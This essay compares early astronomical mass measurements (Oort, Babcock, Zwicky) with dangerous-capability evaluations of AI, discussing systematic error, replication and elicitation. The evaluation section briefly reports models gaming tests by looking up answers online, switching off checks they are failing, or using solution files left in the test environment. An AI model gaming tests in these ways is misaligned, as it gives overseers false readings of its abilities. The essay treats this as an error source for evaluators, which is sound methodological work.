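# Early astronomical measurements that proved wrong, and what they imply for unreplicated reports of dangerous AI capabilities

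## The question, and how a measurement can be wrong

Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity but do not see it. In 1932 the Dutch astronomer Jan Oort estimated the mass near the Sun, and in 1939 the American astronomer Horace Babcock published a rotation curve of Andromeda, a plot of orbital speed against distance from that galaxy's centre. Histories of dark matter often describe both measurements as early signs of it that later work overturned, though sources disagree on whether either man was wrong. Since 2023, AI companies, government institutes and university groups have been testing whether AI systems can do things that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, copying themselves to other machines or helping untrained people with hazardous biology. Some results became public before anyone outside the original team had repeated the test.

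Should readers discount first reports of dangerous AI capabilities because striking early measurements in astronomy later proved wrong? The argument for discounting them is that an anomalous measurement, one that conflicts with accepted theory or earlier data, is more likely than an ordinary one to come from a mistake. A first report of a dangerous capability is often an anomalous measurement, so it seems reasonable to wait for a second. Whether the astronomical record supports this depends on what the later measurements overturned, and on whether AI tests go wrong in the same ways.

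### Three layers of a report

A report of an anomaly usually contains three claims: a measured number, a discrepancy between that number and the expected value, and an explanation of the discrepancy. Readers tend to accept or reject all three together, though they rest on different evidence.

In an invented case, a town's reservoir meter shows 1,000 cubic metres of water leaving each day, while the customers' meters add up to 800. The engineer concludes that 200 cubic metres are going missing and blames a cracked main.

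Suppose the main is cracked, but the reservoir meter runs high and the true outflow is 950 cubic metres. The reading was wrong, but 150 cubic metres are still missing. Suppose instead that the meter is exact, but the engineer left a dairy that uses 195 cubic metres off the list of customers. The reading is then correct, and the dairy accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy. The main may still be cracked and losing the last five cubic metres, but the engineer no longer has much reason to think so. Or perhaps the meters and the list are all correct and 200 cubic metres are missing, but the main is sound and somebody has tapped it without a meter.

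So even if a critic proves that the reservoir meter ran high, the town may still have a leak. Similarly, "later measurements overturned it" is incomplete without saying whether they overturned the number, the discrepancy or the explanation. In a report on an AI system, the number is usually a test score, the discrepancy is the gap between that score and what earlier systems or people of known skill achieve, and the explanation is that the system has acquired a dangerous ability.

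### Dark matter and the mass-to-light ratio

Astronomers look for dark matter with a calculation much like the engineer's. They work out the mass needed to explain the motions of stars or galaxies, add up the mass they can see, and compare the two.

In the 1930s the term "dark matter" covered more than it does now. The physicists Bertone and Hooper show in *A History of Dark Matter* (2016) that astronomers of the time meant faint stars, gas and dust. The Swedish astronomer Knut Lundmark, for example, wrote in 1930 of "extinguished stars, dark clouds, meteors, comets, and so on". The view that most dark matter consists of particles unlike ordinary atoms became widely accepted decades later.

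The mass-to-light ratio is the mass of a system divided by its light output, both in units of the Sun. The Sun's ratio is 1, and a system with the mass of 10 billion Suns and the light of 2 billion has a ratio of 5. The review *Dark Matter* (2009) describes how astronomers can calculate the ratio for each region of a galaxy, using rotation data to find the distribution of mass and brightness measurements to find the distribution of light.

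A high ratio suggests matter that gives off little light, but it can also mean that some light was absorbed before it reached us. Lundmark's ratios for five galaxies ranged from 6 to 100. Erik Holmberg argued in 1937 that absorption had caused the spread, and that correcting for it brought all the ratios to between 6 and 7.

When the Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky studied the Coma Cluster, a swarm of galaxies, in 1937, he was right that it had far more mass than its light suggested, but his figure was badly wrong and so was his explanation. He calculated a mass-to-light ratio of about 500. To estimate the cluster's distance, he used the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, which was then put at 558 kilometres per second per megaparsec. The modern value is about 67. Too large a constant puts the cluster too near. Since the inferred mass rises in proportion to distance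 and the inferred light rises with its square, a constant 8.3 times too large makes the ratio 8.3 times too large as well. Correcting for this gives a ratio of about 60, which, as Bertone and Hooper point out, still implies dark matter in some form. Zwicky thought this matter was cold stars, solid bodies and gas, but later measurements ruled out ordinary matter as the main ingredient.

### Random and systematic error

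Zwicky could have observed Coma for another ten years without finding the mistake in the Hubble constant, because the error was systematic. A systematic error comes from a fault in the instrument, method or assumptions that pushes every measurement the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks when many are averaged.

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard international guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), attributes random error to unpredictable changes in conditions and gives its expected value as zero, so high and low errors cancel in the long run. *Systematic uncertainty*, a University of Liverpool physics page, defines systematic error as the difference that would remain between the average and the true value after infinitely many measurements, and calls it "a reproducible inaccuracy".

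If a kitchen scale reads 30 grams too high and also wobbles by about 20 grams, five weighings of a bag of flour that weighs exactly 1,000 grams might give 1,052, 1,013, 1,041, 1,008 and 1,036 grams. The average is 1,030 grams. In this tidy example, averaging cancels the wobble completely but leaves the full 30-gram error.

Taking more weighings reduces the random error but not the constant one. The typical random error of an average is the scatter of single readings divided by the square root of the number of readings. If the scatter is 20 grams, the random error is about 9 grams after five readings, 2 after a hundred and 0.2 after ten thousand. After a hundred weighings, a cook would report 1,030 grams, give or take 2, but the true weight would be 30 grams away, fifteen times that margin.

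A small error bar is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. JCGM notes that an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error but can't be included in the stated uncertainty. The Hubble constant Zwicky borrowed had an estimated uncertainty of 10 to 20% but was too high by a factor of eight. Once someone recognises the fault, it is often easy to correct. The cook puts a certified one-kilogram weight on the scale, sees 1,030 grams, and subtracts 30 grams from later readings. The correction adds a little uncertainty because it is itself a measurement.

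Besides faulty instruments, JCGM lists several sources of error: loose definitions of the quantity, unrepresentative samples, inexact constants taken from elsewhere, and approximations built into the method. It also warns that random error in one measurement can become systematic error in the next if the second uses the first's result as an input, which fits Coma well.

### Three kinds of check

A rerun repeats the same test with the same materials and method. A reanalysis is a new analysis of the original data by other people or with other methods. An independent replication is a new measurement of the same quantity by other people with other instruments or tests.

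These terms need definitions because researchers use "reproducibility" and "replication" loosely. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation ran "Reproducibility projects" that collected new data, which most people would call replication. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work that reuses the original data and code, and "replicability" for work that collects new data. Under those definitions, a rerun and an independent replication fall into the same category because both collect new data, although they catch different errors.

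A cook who weighs the flour again on the same scale will see the readings vary and learn that 1,052 was partly bad luck, but every reading will still include the scale's 30-gram error. A rerun can reveal random error and one-off blunders, but it can also make a systematic error look more credible.

Reanalysis adds no new readings, so it cannot reduce the scatter, though it can show that the first team understated it. It works best on systematic errors introduced after the readings were taken, such as an arithmetic slip, a wrong constant or a doubtful assumption. Replacing 558 with 67 is a reanalysis. Reanalysis usually cannot detect a fault in the readings themselves, because figures from a bad scale look much like figures from a good one.

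Independent replication can find both kinds of error. A second scale of a different make is unlikely to read 30 grams high as well. If the two averages differ by more than the wobble can explain, at least one scale has a fault, and the cook still has to find out which. But if both makers calibrated their scales against the same bad weight, the scales will agree even though both are wrong.

The National Academies warn that a successful replication does not guarantee the original result and that a single failure does not refute it. A second study may also be too imprecise to confirm or refute the first. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. When a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Other researchers used the same data to compare the original effects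 with the range of values that each repeat allowed, and counted 77% as replicated.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what reports of chemical and biological evaluations need to tell readers.

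Evaluators start by choosing which version of the model to test and whether to leave its safeguards on. A model with safeguards may refuse questions it could have answered, and its score then understates the capabilities available to someone who bypasses them. McCaslin and colleagues think evaluators should ideally test the model both with and without safeguards.

The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to long assignments where the model works as an agent, using software tools and choosing its own next steps. Tasks are stand-ins for the real harm, and their difficulty limits what a score can prove. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a fairly easy multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence of that skill, and the model needs further testing.

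Errors can also come from elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and training to draw out what a model can do. Evaluators adjust these, look at the results and adjust again, so they may fit the prompts to the quirks of the test. To avoid this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and taking the final score only from separate tasks that evaluators did not look at during tuning.

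Evaluators score a model's answers using an answer key, human experts or a second AI model whose grades they have checked against human ones. Because the answers vary from one attempt to the next, evaluators run each task several times to reduce random error, as repeated weighing does. They also have to choose whether to report the average, which describes typical behaviour, or the best attempt, which may be more worrying if one dangerous answer is enough to do damage.

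The last step is to compare the model's score with people's scores. A score of 47% is hard to interpret without knowing how experts or novices do on the same test, how many of them took it and under what conditions. Uplift studies instead measure how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it.

When elicitation is weak, the score is a lower bound on ability. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it did not do it with the prompts, tools and budget it was given. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of the budget alone, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). About 8% of the tasks in a set of hacking tests were solved only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably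 complete tasks that take a skilled person around 40 minutes; with 50 million, it could complete tasks that take around four hours. For elicitation techniques in general, AISI cites gains comparable to using five to twenty times more computing power in training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, calls a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

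Scores understate true ability by different amounts in different subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared seven benchmarks and found that computing budgets larger than the usual published ones brought substantial gains in advanced mathematics and hacking, but much smaller gains on a health benchmark and two software engineering benchmarks. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

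The lower bound also holds only if the successes are real. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists loopholes such as looking up the answers online, switching off checks that the model is failing, and finding solution files left in the test environment. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. These systematic errors raise scores, whereas weak elicitation lowers them, and a rerun will reproduce either. To find them, someone has to reanalyze the results by reading the records of what the model did, or build a different test. Outsiders often have too little information to do that. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the reports that accompany new models lack sufficient information on how the developers ran their evaluations and what the results were.

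## Oort's 1932 estimate of the mass near the Sun

The Milky Way is a flattened disk of stars and gas, and the Sun lies close to its middle plane. Oort wanted to know how much matter the disk contains near the Sun. Many stars are too faint to see, so instead of counting them he used the motions of brighter stars to measure the gravity of everything around them. He was already interested in the problem by 1926, when, according to *Lessons from the Milky Way* (2014), he took up a post at Leiden with a public lecture on "Non-light emitting matter in the Stellar System".

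### How bobbing stars reveal mass

As stars circle the centre of the Galaxy, they bob up and down through its plane. Gravity slows a star that rises above the plane until it stops rising and falls back. The star is moving fastest up or down when it crosses the plane, and it slows again on the other side. The more mass the disk contains, the harder it pulls, and the less height a star gains from a given speed.

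To get from these motions to a density, astronomers first compare the speeds of stars with the heights they reach. This gives the pull, K, at each height, z. They then work out how fast the pull grows with height. Near the Sun the disk is much like a wide, flat slab. For a star 50 parsecs above the plane (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), the matter higher up cancels the matter more than 50 parsecs below the plane, so the star feels only the layer in between. At 60 parsecs that layer is thicker and the pull is stronger. The denser the layer, the faster the pull grows:

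density = −(1/4πG) × dK/dz

Here G is the gravitational constant and dK/dz is the change in pull per unit of height. The minus sign appears because the pull on a star above the plane points downwards. The full formula also has a term for the Galaxy's rotation, which lowers the result by just under a tenth with Oort's figures.

Close to the plane the pull is proportional to height, just as the force of a spring is proportional to its stretch. A star therefore takes the same time to bob whether it goes high or low, and the time depends only on the density: it is 2π divided by the square root of 4πG times the density. At 0.092 solar masses per cubic parsec, the figure Oort arrived at, a complete cycle takes about 87 million years. At 0.15 it takes about 68 million. (All densities below are in solar masses per cubic parsec unless another unit is given.)

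Nobody can time a cycle that long, so astronomers take a snapshot of many stars of the same kind. If the stars have mixed and settled into a steady state, astronomers can calculate the density from the spread of their vertical speeds and heights. The density is proportional to the square of the ratio of speed to height. Suppose a group has a typical vertical speed of 12 kilometres per second and a typical height of 170 parsecs. Ignoring the Galaxy's rotation, the density is 0.092 solar masses per cubic parsec. Overestimating the speeds by 10% would give 0.112 (21% too high), while overestimating the heights by 10% would give 0.076 (17% too low). Holmberg and Flynn found the same sensitivity in real data in *The local density of matter mapped by Hipparcos* (1999), where a speed error of only half a kilometre per second would have shifted their density by 20%.

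Errors in distance are harder to deal with because they can affect both the speeds and the heights of stars. The Estonian astronomer Grigori Kuzmin explained this in a 1955 paper, translated in *Etudes on the Dynamics of Stellar Systems* (2022). If astronomers calculate speeds by multiplying a star's drift across the sky by its distance, a distance that is 10% too large inflates both speed and height, and the errors cancel when they calculate the density. If they measure speeds from the Doppler shift of starlight, the distance error affects only the heights, so the density is wrong. Oort had used Doppler shifts for the bright stars that carried most weight in the comparison with Kuzmin's work.

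### Oort's measurement

In *The force exerted by the stellar system* (1932), Oort set out to measure the gravitational pull towards the plane of the Galaxy. He used the speeds of more than 500 stars, many of them towards the Galaxy's poles, where motion towards or away from Earth is mostly vertical. He took the heights from Pieter van Rhijn's estimates of how quickly stars of each true brightness thin out away from the plane. The speeds and heights therefore came from different sets of stars.

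According to Kuzmin's paper, Oort next grouped the stars by true brightness and represented the speeds in each group as a sum of two or three bell curves. He then calculated the pull at each height up to 600 parsecs by successive approximation. The pull rose in nearly a straight line for the first 200 parsecs, as it should in a slab. To turn the pull into a density, Oort built four models of the Galaxy out of uniform spheroids and averaged their results, which gave 6.3 × 10⁻²⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, or about 0.092 solar masses per cubic parsec. Kuzmin later applied the formula directly to Oort's values for the pull and got 0.09 ± 0.01, so using the models had made little difference.

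Bertone and Hooper list earlier estimates of 0.099 from Jacobus Kapteyn and 0.143 from James Jeans, both in 1922, and 0.217 from Bertil Lindblad in 1926. Oort called his agreement with Kapteyn "unexpectedly good", given how much their data and treatment differed. Kapteyn had placed the Sun near the centre of the Galaxy, and *Lessons from the Milky Way* describes his picture of the Galaxy in the plane as "completely wrong", because it left out interstellar absorption and the way the Galaxy rotates, but his vertical result survived. Oort (1952) pointed out in *Problems of Galactic Structure* that absorption hardly affects observations made at right angles to the plane.

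Ernst Öpik, then at Moscow University, made a good estimate even earlier, in 1915, but drew a wrong conclusion from it. His paper, now available in English as *The question of selective absorption of light in space* (2022), gives a density equivalent to 0.100, and he found that the known stars accounted for all of it. Gas thick enough to redden starlight noticeably would have far outweighed the stars, so he judged such reddening "absolutely improbable". Interstellar matter does redden starlight, and Holmberg and Flynn had to correct their star counts for it.

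Oort then estimated how much of the total was stars. The Estonian astronomer Jaan Einasto, in his 2013 review *Dark Matter*, gives Oort's figure for the visible stars as 0.038, less than half of the 0.092 total. But Oort knew that his catalogues missed faint stars, and when he extended the observed trend to include them, the mass of the stars came close to the total calculated from stellar motions. He concluded that "nebulous or meteoric matter", meaning gas, dust and small solid bodies, came to less than 0.05, and was probably less than the mass of the visible stars, "possibly much less".

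Oort revised his estimate in a lecture in December 1951. After slight corrections to the 1932 value, he put the required density at 0.080. Known stars supplied 0.050 and interstellar gas 0.012. He attributed the remaining 20% or so to stars too faint to have been found. He described all of these values as "rather uncertain".

### Conflicting accounts of what Oort found

Historians and astronomers disagree about both what Oort concluded and whether he was right. Holmberg and Flynn credit him with first proposing that the disk might contain a lot of unobserved matter, and write that he could not account for about a third of its mass. *Astrophysical and cosmological probes of dark matter* (2012) states that he agreed with Jeans, who had argued that there were two dark stars for every bright one. *Two hundred years of galactic studies in Tartu Observatory* (2010) reports that he found a density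 more than twice that of visible matter.

Einasto has given two conflicting accounts of Oort's result. In his 2004 review, *Dark Matter*, he wrote that Oort disagreed with Öpik and found up to twice as much matter as the visible stars contain. In a 2011 review, also called *Dark Matter*, he wrote that Oort agreed with Öpik and Kapteyn that known kinds of star could explain the total mass near the Sun, given a reasonable allowance for faint dwarfs.

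Most of the conflict comes from differences over which stars count as visible. Oort's total is 2.4 times the mass of the stars he could observe, but it is close to the visible mass if the faint stars he expected are included. Including them fits his own words better, since he set an upper limit on nebulous matter and suggested that the true amount might be far below it. His total was also much nearer to Kapteyn's than to Jeans's.

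Some accounts of Oort's estimate are mistaken. *Interstellar Matter*, an online text, gives about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ grams per cubic centimetre as the density of gas and dust alone, but that is roughly Oort's figure for all matter, including stars. Sources also use the term "Oort limit" differently. Einasto's 2004 review uses it for the claim that total matter may be twice the visible matter, while *Pieter Johannes van Rhijn, Kapteyn's Astronomical Laboratory* (2022) uses it for the total mass in a column through the disk.

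### Sixty years of disagreement

The first follow-up, by van Rhijn and Schwassmann, strengthened Oort's conclusion using fainter stars of many more types, although Oort had used van Rhijn's star counts in the original study.

In 1952 Kuzmin estimated the density at 0.05 ± 0.01, a little over half of Oort's figure. He used white A stars and orange K giants near the plane, and took their speeds from their drift across the sky. The two estimates differed by much more than their stated errors allowed, and Kuzmin inferred that "rather significant systematic errors" had affected at least one of them. After reviewing the possible errors in both, he settled in 1955 on 0.077 ± 0.008. Einasto describes this figure as a weighted mean that Kuzmin reached after examining earlier results, including Oort's, so it was only partly an independent check.

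Kuzmin did not accept a 1952 estimate by another Soviet astronomer, Safronov, as independent confirmation of Oort's density. Safronov's figure was almost identical to Oort's, but he had used Oort's value for the pull as an input. Safronov also tried a second method that did not depend on Oort's pull. It also gave a density close to Oort's, but it relied on poorly known details of how mass is spread through the Galaxy.

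In 1960 E. R. Hill and Oort himself, in separate studies, found considerably higher densities and argued that much of the disk was dark. In 1972 *The Gravitational Acceleration Perpendicular to the Galactic Plane* reported values between 0.19 and 0.28 solar masses per cubic parsec from A stars near the north pole of the Galaxy, two to three times Oort's original figure. Several attempts to trace the gravitational pull to greater heights gave curves that implied a negative density somewhere above the plane, which is impossible.

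In 1984, John Bahcall made the most influential case for a dark disk. He divided the visible matter into many components, each with its own density and spread of speeds, and calculated how they would settle in their combined gravity. His inventory was more careful than Oort's, but a great deal of mass was still missing. Some reviewers report that he found half as much unseen matter as visible matter, while others report about equal amounts.

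In 1989 Konrad Kuijken and Gerard Gilmore observed faint K dwarfs towards the Galaxy's south pole and found little evidence of dark matter in the disk. The editors of the English translation of Öpik report that the two also found flaws in Bahcall's study, and that their reanalysis of F dwarfs and K giants showed no missing mass.

In 1992 Bahcall, Chris Flynn and Andrew Gould studied a new sample of bright K giants and again found a large dark component, though with weaker statistical support. Two years later Flynn and Burkhard Fuchs added nearby K giants to the sample, and the best fit fell to 20% dark matter. Flynn was an author of the 1999 study that found no compelling evidence for any.

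### Better distances from space

Until the 1990s astronomers had to estimate the distances of most of these stars from their brightness. The European satellite Hipparcos measured distances directly, from the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. Holmberg and Flynn used its data to count 2,026 A stars within 200 parsecs and 3,080 F stars within 100 parsecs. They used the vertical speeds of about 1,400 of these stars, all at low galactic latitudes. That was less than three times as many as Oort had used, so the improvement came mainly from better distances and from using the same samples for speeds and heights.

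Holmberg and Flynn (2000) found a total density of 0.102 ± 0.010 solar masses per cubic parsec, against 0.095 in visible matter. The difference, 0.007, is smaller than the uncertainty. Two other groups using Hipparcos data got 0.076 ± 0.015 and 0.11 ± 0.01. Those two values differ by nearly twice their combined uncertainty even though the data came from the same satellite, so the choice of stars and method still affected the results more than the error bars account for.

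Einasto and Peeter Tenjes, who edited the translation of Öpik, give a more recent value of 0.097 ± 0.013 and say that four studies based on Gaia, the successor to Hipparcos, fully confirm it. They put stars and gas at 0.084 ± 0.012 and dark matter at 0.013 ± 0.003. Simply subtracting stars and gas from the total would leave an uncertainty of about 0.018 on the dark matter, larger than the amount itself, so the much smaller margin must rest on additional evidence.

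| Year | Source of the estimate | Total density near the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Öpik | 0.100 |
| 1922 | Kapteyn | 0.099 |
| 1922 | Jeans | 0.143 |
| 1926 | Lindblad | 0.217 |
| 1932 | Oort | 0.092 |
| 1952 | Kuzmin | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| 1955 | Kuzmin, weighted mean | 0.077 ± 0.008 |
| 1972 | A stars near the north galactic pole | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| 1997 | Pham, Hipparcos | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| 1998 | Crézé and colleagues, Hipparcos | 0.076 ± 0.015 |
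| 1999 | Holmberg and Flynn, Hipparcos | 0.102 ± 0.010 |
| 2022 | Value given by Einasto and Tenjes | 0.097 ± 0.013 |

### Was the 1932 measurement incorrect?

Oort's figure for the total density, 0.092, is about 5% below the value Einasto and Tenjes give and well within that value's uncertainty. Einasto wrote in a 2011 review that modern data have confirmed the results of Kapteyn, Oort and Kuzmin. Short histories of dark matter often call Oort's measurement incorrect, but that is hard to defend for the total density.

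Oort was probably lucky to come so close. Kuzmin estimated the error in the pull at 10 to 15%, not counting any systematic error, and thought the result might be significantly too high. Oort's "slightly corrected" 1951 figure of 0.080 was further from the modern value than his original one, and his 1960 study was even further off, despite drawing on nearly three more decades of observations. None of this makes the 1932 number wrong, but a reader in 1932 could not have known that it would hold up better than Lindblad's.

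The later measurements overturned the claim that the disk contains a large amount of dark matter. Hill, Bahcall and Oort himself in 1960 made that claim much more strongly than Oort had in 1932, when he thought ordinary faint stars could fill most of the gap. *Dark Matter*, a 2010 review of the astronomical evidence, says that the 1932 result "used to be counted" as the first sign of dark matter in the Galaxy and that astronomers no longer see it as proof of dark matter in the disk. This fairly describes how the interpretation changed, which could have happened even if the measured density was correct.

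Oort's total was more accurate than his explanation of the gap. By Holmberg and Flynn's count, most of the mass he was missing was gas. In their inventory, stars of every kind, including burnt-out white dwarfs and brown dwarfs too small to shine steadily, add up to about 0.044, only a little more than the 0.038 Oort had for visible stars alone. Gas adds up to 0.050, which is four times what he allowed for it in 1951 and right at the limit he set for nebulous matter in 1932.

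There is dark matter near the Sun, but Oort could not have detected it because the expected amount is no larger than the uncertainty in his total. The rotation of galaxies suggests that they sit inside large, roughly spherical halos of dark matter, and models of the Milky Way's halo predict a density near the Sun of about 0.01 solar masses per cubic parsec. *Galaxy Masses* (2013) puts the density of visible matter there at 0.091, six to ten times that of the expected dark matter.

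Whether the missing matter lay in the disk or the halo also affects what it could have been. Binney (2015) explains in *The Oort Limit* that astronomers do not expect dark matter made of something other than ordinary atoms to settle into a thin disk. Unlike gas, such dark matter can't radiate away energy and sink towards the plane. If Bahcall had been right about a heavy disk, the most likely explanation would have been dim stars or planet-sized bodies, so even a confirmed result would have been weak evidence for a new kind of particle.

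The philosopher Simon Allzén makes a related objection to how physicists tell this history. In a 2024 paper, *Dark Matter*, he argues that they single out Kapteyn, Jeans and Oort because these men studied the motions of stars, as dark matter researchers do now. Other astronomers of the time used the term "dark matter" for clouds that block starlight, and saw no reason to distinguish these clouds from the unseen mass inferred from stars' motions. In 1927 the Dutch astronomer Anton Pannekoek asked whether the dark clouds might supply some of the missing gravity. Modern inventories include so much gas that, for the disk, the possibility he raised was closer to the truth than an explanation based on unknown particles.

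### The 2012 claim of no dark matter near the Sun

The argument resumed in 2012, this time over the halo. Christian Moni Bidin and colleagues analysed about 400 red giants, most of them well over 1,000 parsecs from the plane. Nearly all of the disk's matter lies beneath a star at that height, so the disk's pull hardly grows any further, and a halo should show up as a continued increase in the total pull. They found no such increase. Visible matter alone explained the stars' motions, so they concluded that there was little or no dark matter near the Sun. If they were right, either the Milky Way's halo had a very odd shape or the standard account of galaxies was in doubt.

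Within months, Jo Bovy and Scott Tremaine reanalysed the data and traced the result to Moni Bidin and colleagues' assumption that the average speed at which their stars circle the Galaxy is the same at every distance from its centre. Bovy and Tremaine argued that this was implausible for stars so distant from the plane, whose orbits are far from circular. They assumed instead that the speed of a circular orbit in the plane is the same at every distance, which observations support. With that change, the same stars gave a dark matter density of 0.008 ± 0.003 solar masses per cubic parsec, in line with predictions from models of the halo.

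## Babcock's 1939 rotation curve of Andromeda

Oort had measured the gravity of one small patch of the Milky Way. Seven years later Horace Babcock, who had just finished his doctorate at the Lick Observatory in California, published measurements of a whole galaxy in *The rotation of the Andromeda Nebula* (1939). He found far more mass in Andromeda's outer parts than he would expect from their light.

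### From a spectrum to a mass

A spectrograph spreads light out by wavelength. Glowing gas emits light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as bright lines at known positions in the spectrum. The lines shift towards the blue if the gas is approaching and towards the red if it is receding. The shift divided by the wavelength equals the speed of the gas divided by the speed of light.

Andromeda as a whole is approaching the Sun at about 300 kilometres per second, so astronomers subtract this speed first. The remaining motion is mostly rotation, which carries one side of the galaxy towards us and the other away. For example, Rubin and Ford's *Rotation of the Andromeda Nebula from a Spectroscopic Survey of Emission Regions* (1970) reports that a gas cloud near the south-western edge is approaching at 513 kilometres per second. Subtracting 300 leaves 213, which shifts each spectral line by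 only 0.07% of its wavelength. Because we see the galaxy at a slant, part of the cloud's motion is across our line of sight, and correcting for that gives an orbital speed of 219 kilometres per second.

Speed gives mass because a faster orbit needs a stronger pull to hold it. A body moving in a circle of radius r at speed v needs an acceleration of v²/r. A sphere of mass M supplies GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two equal gives:

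M = v²r/G

Here M is only the mass inside the orbit, because the pulls of mass farther out cancel if the mass is distributed spherically. Course notes from Michigan State University (2009) give M, in Suns, as 232 times the distance from the centre in parsecs times the square of the speed in kilometres per second.

At 20,000 parsecs from Andromeda's centre, Rubin and Ford's curve gives a speed of 206 kilometres per second. The simple formula then gives a mass within that distance of 232 × 20,000 × 206², or about 197 billion Suns. Andromeda is closer to a disk than a sphere, and Rubin and Ford's calculation for a disk gives 165 billion, so the simple formula's result is about 20% too high.

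Suppose an astronomer overstates the speed by 50 percent and gets 309 kilometers per second. Because the formula squares the speed, the mass comes out 2.25 times too large, at 443 billion Suns. The galaxy's light output is still about 13 billion times the Sun's, so its mass-to-light ratio rises from 15 to 34.

The shape of the curve shows where the mass lies. In the solar system, where nearly all the mass is at the centre, a planet twice as far out moves 29% more slowly. Astronomers call such a falling curve Keplerian. If the orbital speed in a galaxy is the same at 10 and 20 kiloparsecs, the larger orbit encloses twice as much mass. If the speed doubles between those distances, as it would on a rigid wheel, the larger orbit encloses eight times as much.

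### What Babcock measured

Babcock used Lick's 36-inch Crossley telescope and a spectrograph built by his supervisor, Nicholas Mayall. He photographed Andromeda's bright central region and a few glowing gas clouds farther out. Exposures ran from 25 minutes to 22 hours for the central region and from 7 to 22 hours for each cloud, and the long ones took several nights. The spectra on his plates were so small that, at one of the lines he measured, misplacing the line by a hundredth of a millimetre would have changed the measured speed by 226 kilometres per second.

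Babcock's curve reached about 100 arcminutes from the centre (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), or 20 kiloparsecs at the distance Rubin and Ford used. The speed rose steeply near the nucleus, dropped almost to zero, then climbed again farther out and was still high at his last points. He wrote that the outer parts had a "nearly constant angular velocity", meaning they turned roughly like a rigid wheel. He called this a "new discrepancy", because astronomers believed that the outer Milky Way's rotation was Keplerian.

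Babcock calculated a mass-to-light ratio of 50 for the galaxy, which he described as much greater than the ratio near the Sun. The ratio also varied widely between the nucleus and the outer parts. To explain the variation, he suggested that absorption might play "a very important role" in the outer spiral, or that "new dynamical considerations" might allow the outer parts to have less mass than he had calculated. He did not propose a large amount of unseen matter. Astronomers in the 1930s counted dust as dark matter, but Babcock invoked dust only to explain why the outer parts looked so faint.

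### How the distance affected the ratio

Babcock's mass-to-light ratio for Andromeda depended on the galaxy's assumed distance, although the speeds he measured did not. As with Zwicky's Coma Cluster, if the assumed distance is too small by some factor, the ratio is too high by the same factor.

Astronomers of the time placed Andromeda much too near. Schwarzschild (1954), in *Mass Distribution and Mass-Luminosity Ratio in Galaxies*, used a distance of 460 kiloparsecs and said this was double the "traditional scale", so the older figure was about 230 kiloparsecs. By the 1960s the accepted distance was 690 kiloparsecs. Rubin (2000), in *One Hundred Years of Rotating Galaxies*, credits Mayall with suspecting in 1951 that the distance was too small, when he compared Andromeda's rotation with the orbital speeds of stars near the Sun.

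Babcock probably used the traditional distance to Andromeda. If so, using 690 kiloparsecs instead lowers his mass-to-light ratio from 50 to about 17, still above the 12 that Rubin and Ford found. Speeds that were too high or different measurements of the galaxy's light could explain the remaining gap.

The outward rise in Babcock's mass-to-light ratio depended on the speeds he measured and on how much light he assigned to each region. An error in the distance to Andromeda does not explain it, because changing the distance multiplies the ratio by the same factor everywhere.

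Babcock's estimate of Andromeda's total mass agreed well with later ones. In *On the Distribution of Mass in Galaxies* (1960), Brandt adjusted six estimates, including Babcock's, to a common distance of 600 kiloparsecs, and all fell between 350 and 400 billion solar masses. But such totals include mass beyond the last measured point. Rubin and Ford calculated that only 57% of Brandt's total lay within 24 kiloparsecs, the limit of their data. The rest came from extending Brandt's formula outwards.

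### Mayall's velocities and Schwarzschild's model

Mayall returned to Andromeda and in 1951 published velocities for many fainter gas clouds, using exposures that often took two nights. Bertone and Hooper place this work at Mount Wilson, but Rubin and Ford, who were in touch with Mayall, say he used the Crossley. If so, his work was closer to a rerun of Babcock's measurements with more targets than to an independent replication.

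Mayall's velocities still cast doubt on the rising curve. Schwarzschild converted them to orbital speeds, averaged them in five groups, and found fairly constant speeds at distances of 25 to 115 arcminutes from the center, with no sign of wheel-like rotation. The outermost point rested on a single observation.

Schwarzschild then asked whether the velocities ruled out the simplest possibility, that mass is spread through the galaxy in the same way as light. He multiplied the measured brightness at each distance by one constant mass-to-light ratio and calculated the orbital speeds that would result. The ratio was the only thing he could adjust, and it could only raise or lower the whole curve. With a ratio of 16, he called the fit "surprisingly good", but added that the observations were too poor to prove that the ratio was constant.

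His calculation also shows how hard it was to test for unseen mass at these distances. He found that if mass follows light, the rotation speed should rise from about 216 kilometres per second at 5 arcminutes to 280 at 80, and start to fall only beyond about 90. A flat or gently rising curve out to 90 arcminutes therefore did not require unseen mass, and Babcock's data ended at about 100.

Mayall's velocities had their own systematic error. Schwarzschild noticed that in them the north-eastern side of the galaxy seemed to rotate about 80 kilometres per second faster than the south-western side. He suspected that the gravity of M32, a small companion galaxy, caused the difference, which he used to estimate M32's mass. His table of results gives M32 a mass-to-light ratio of 200.

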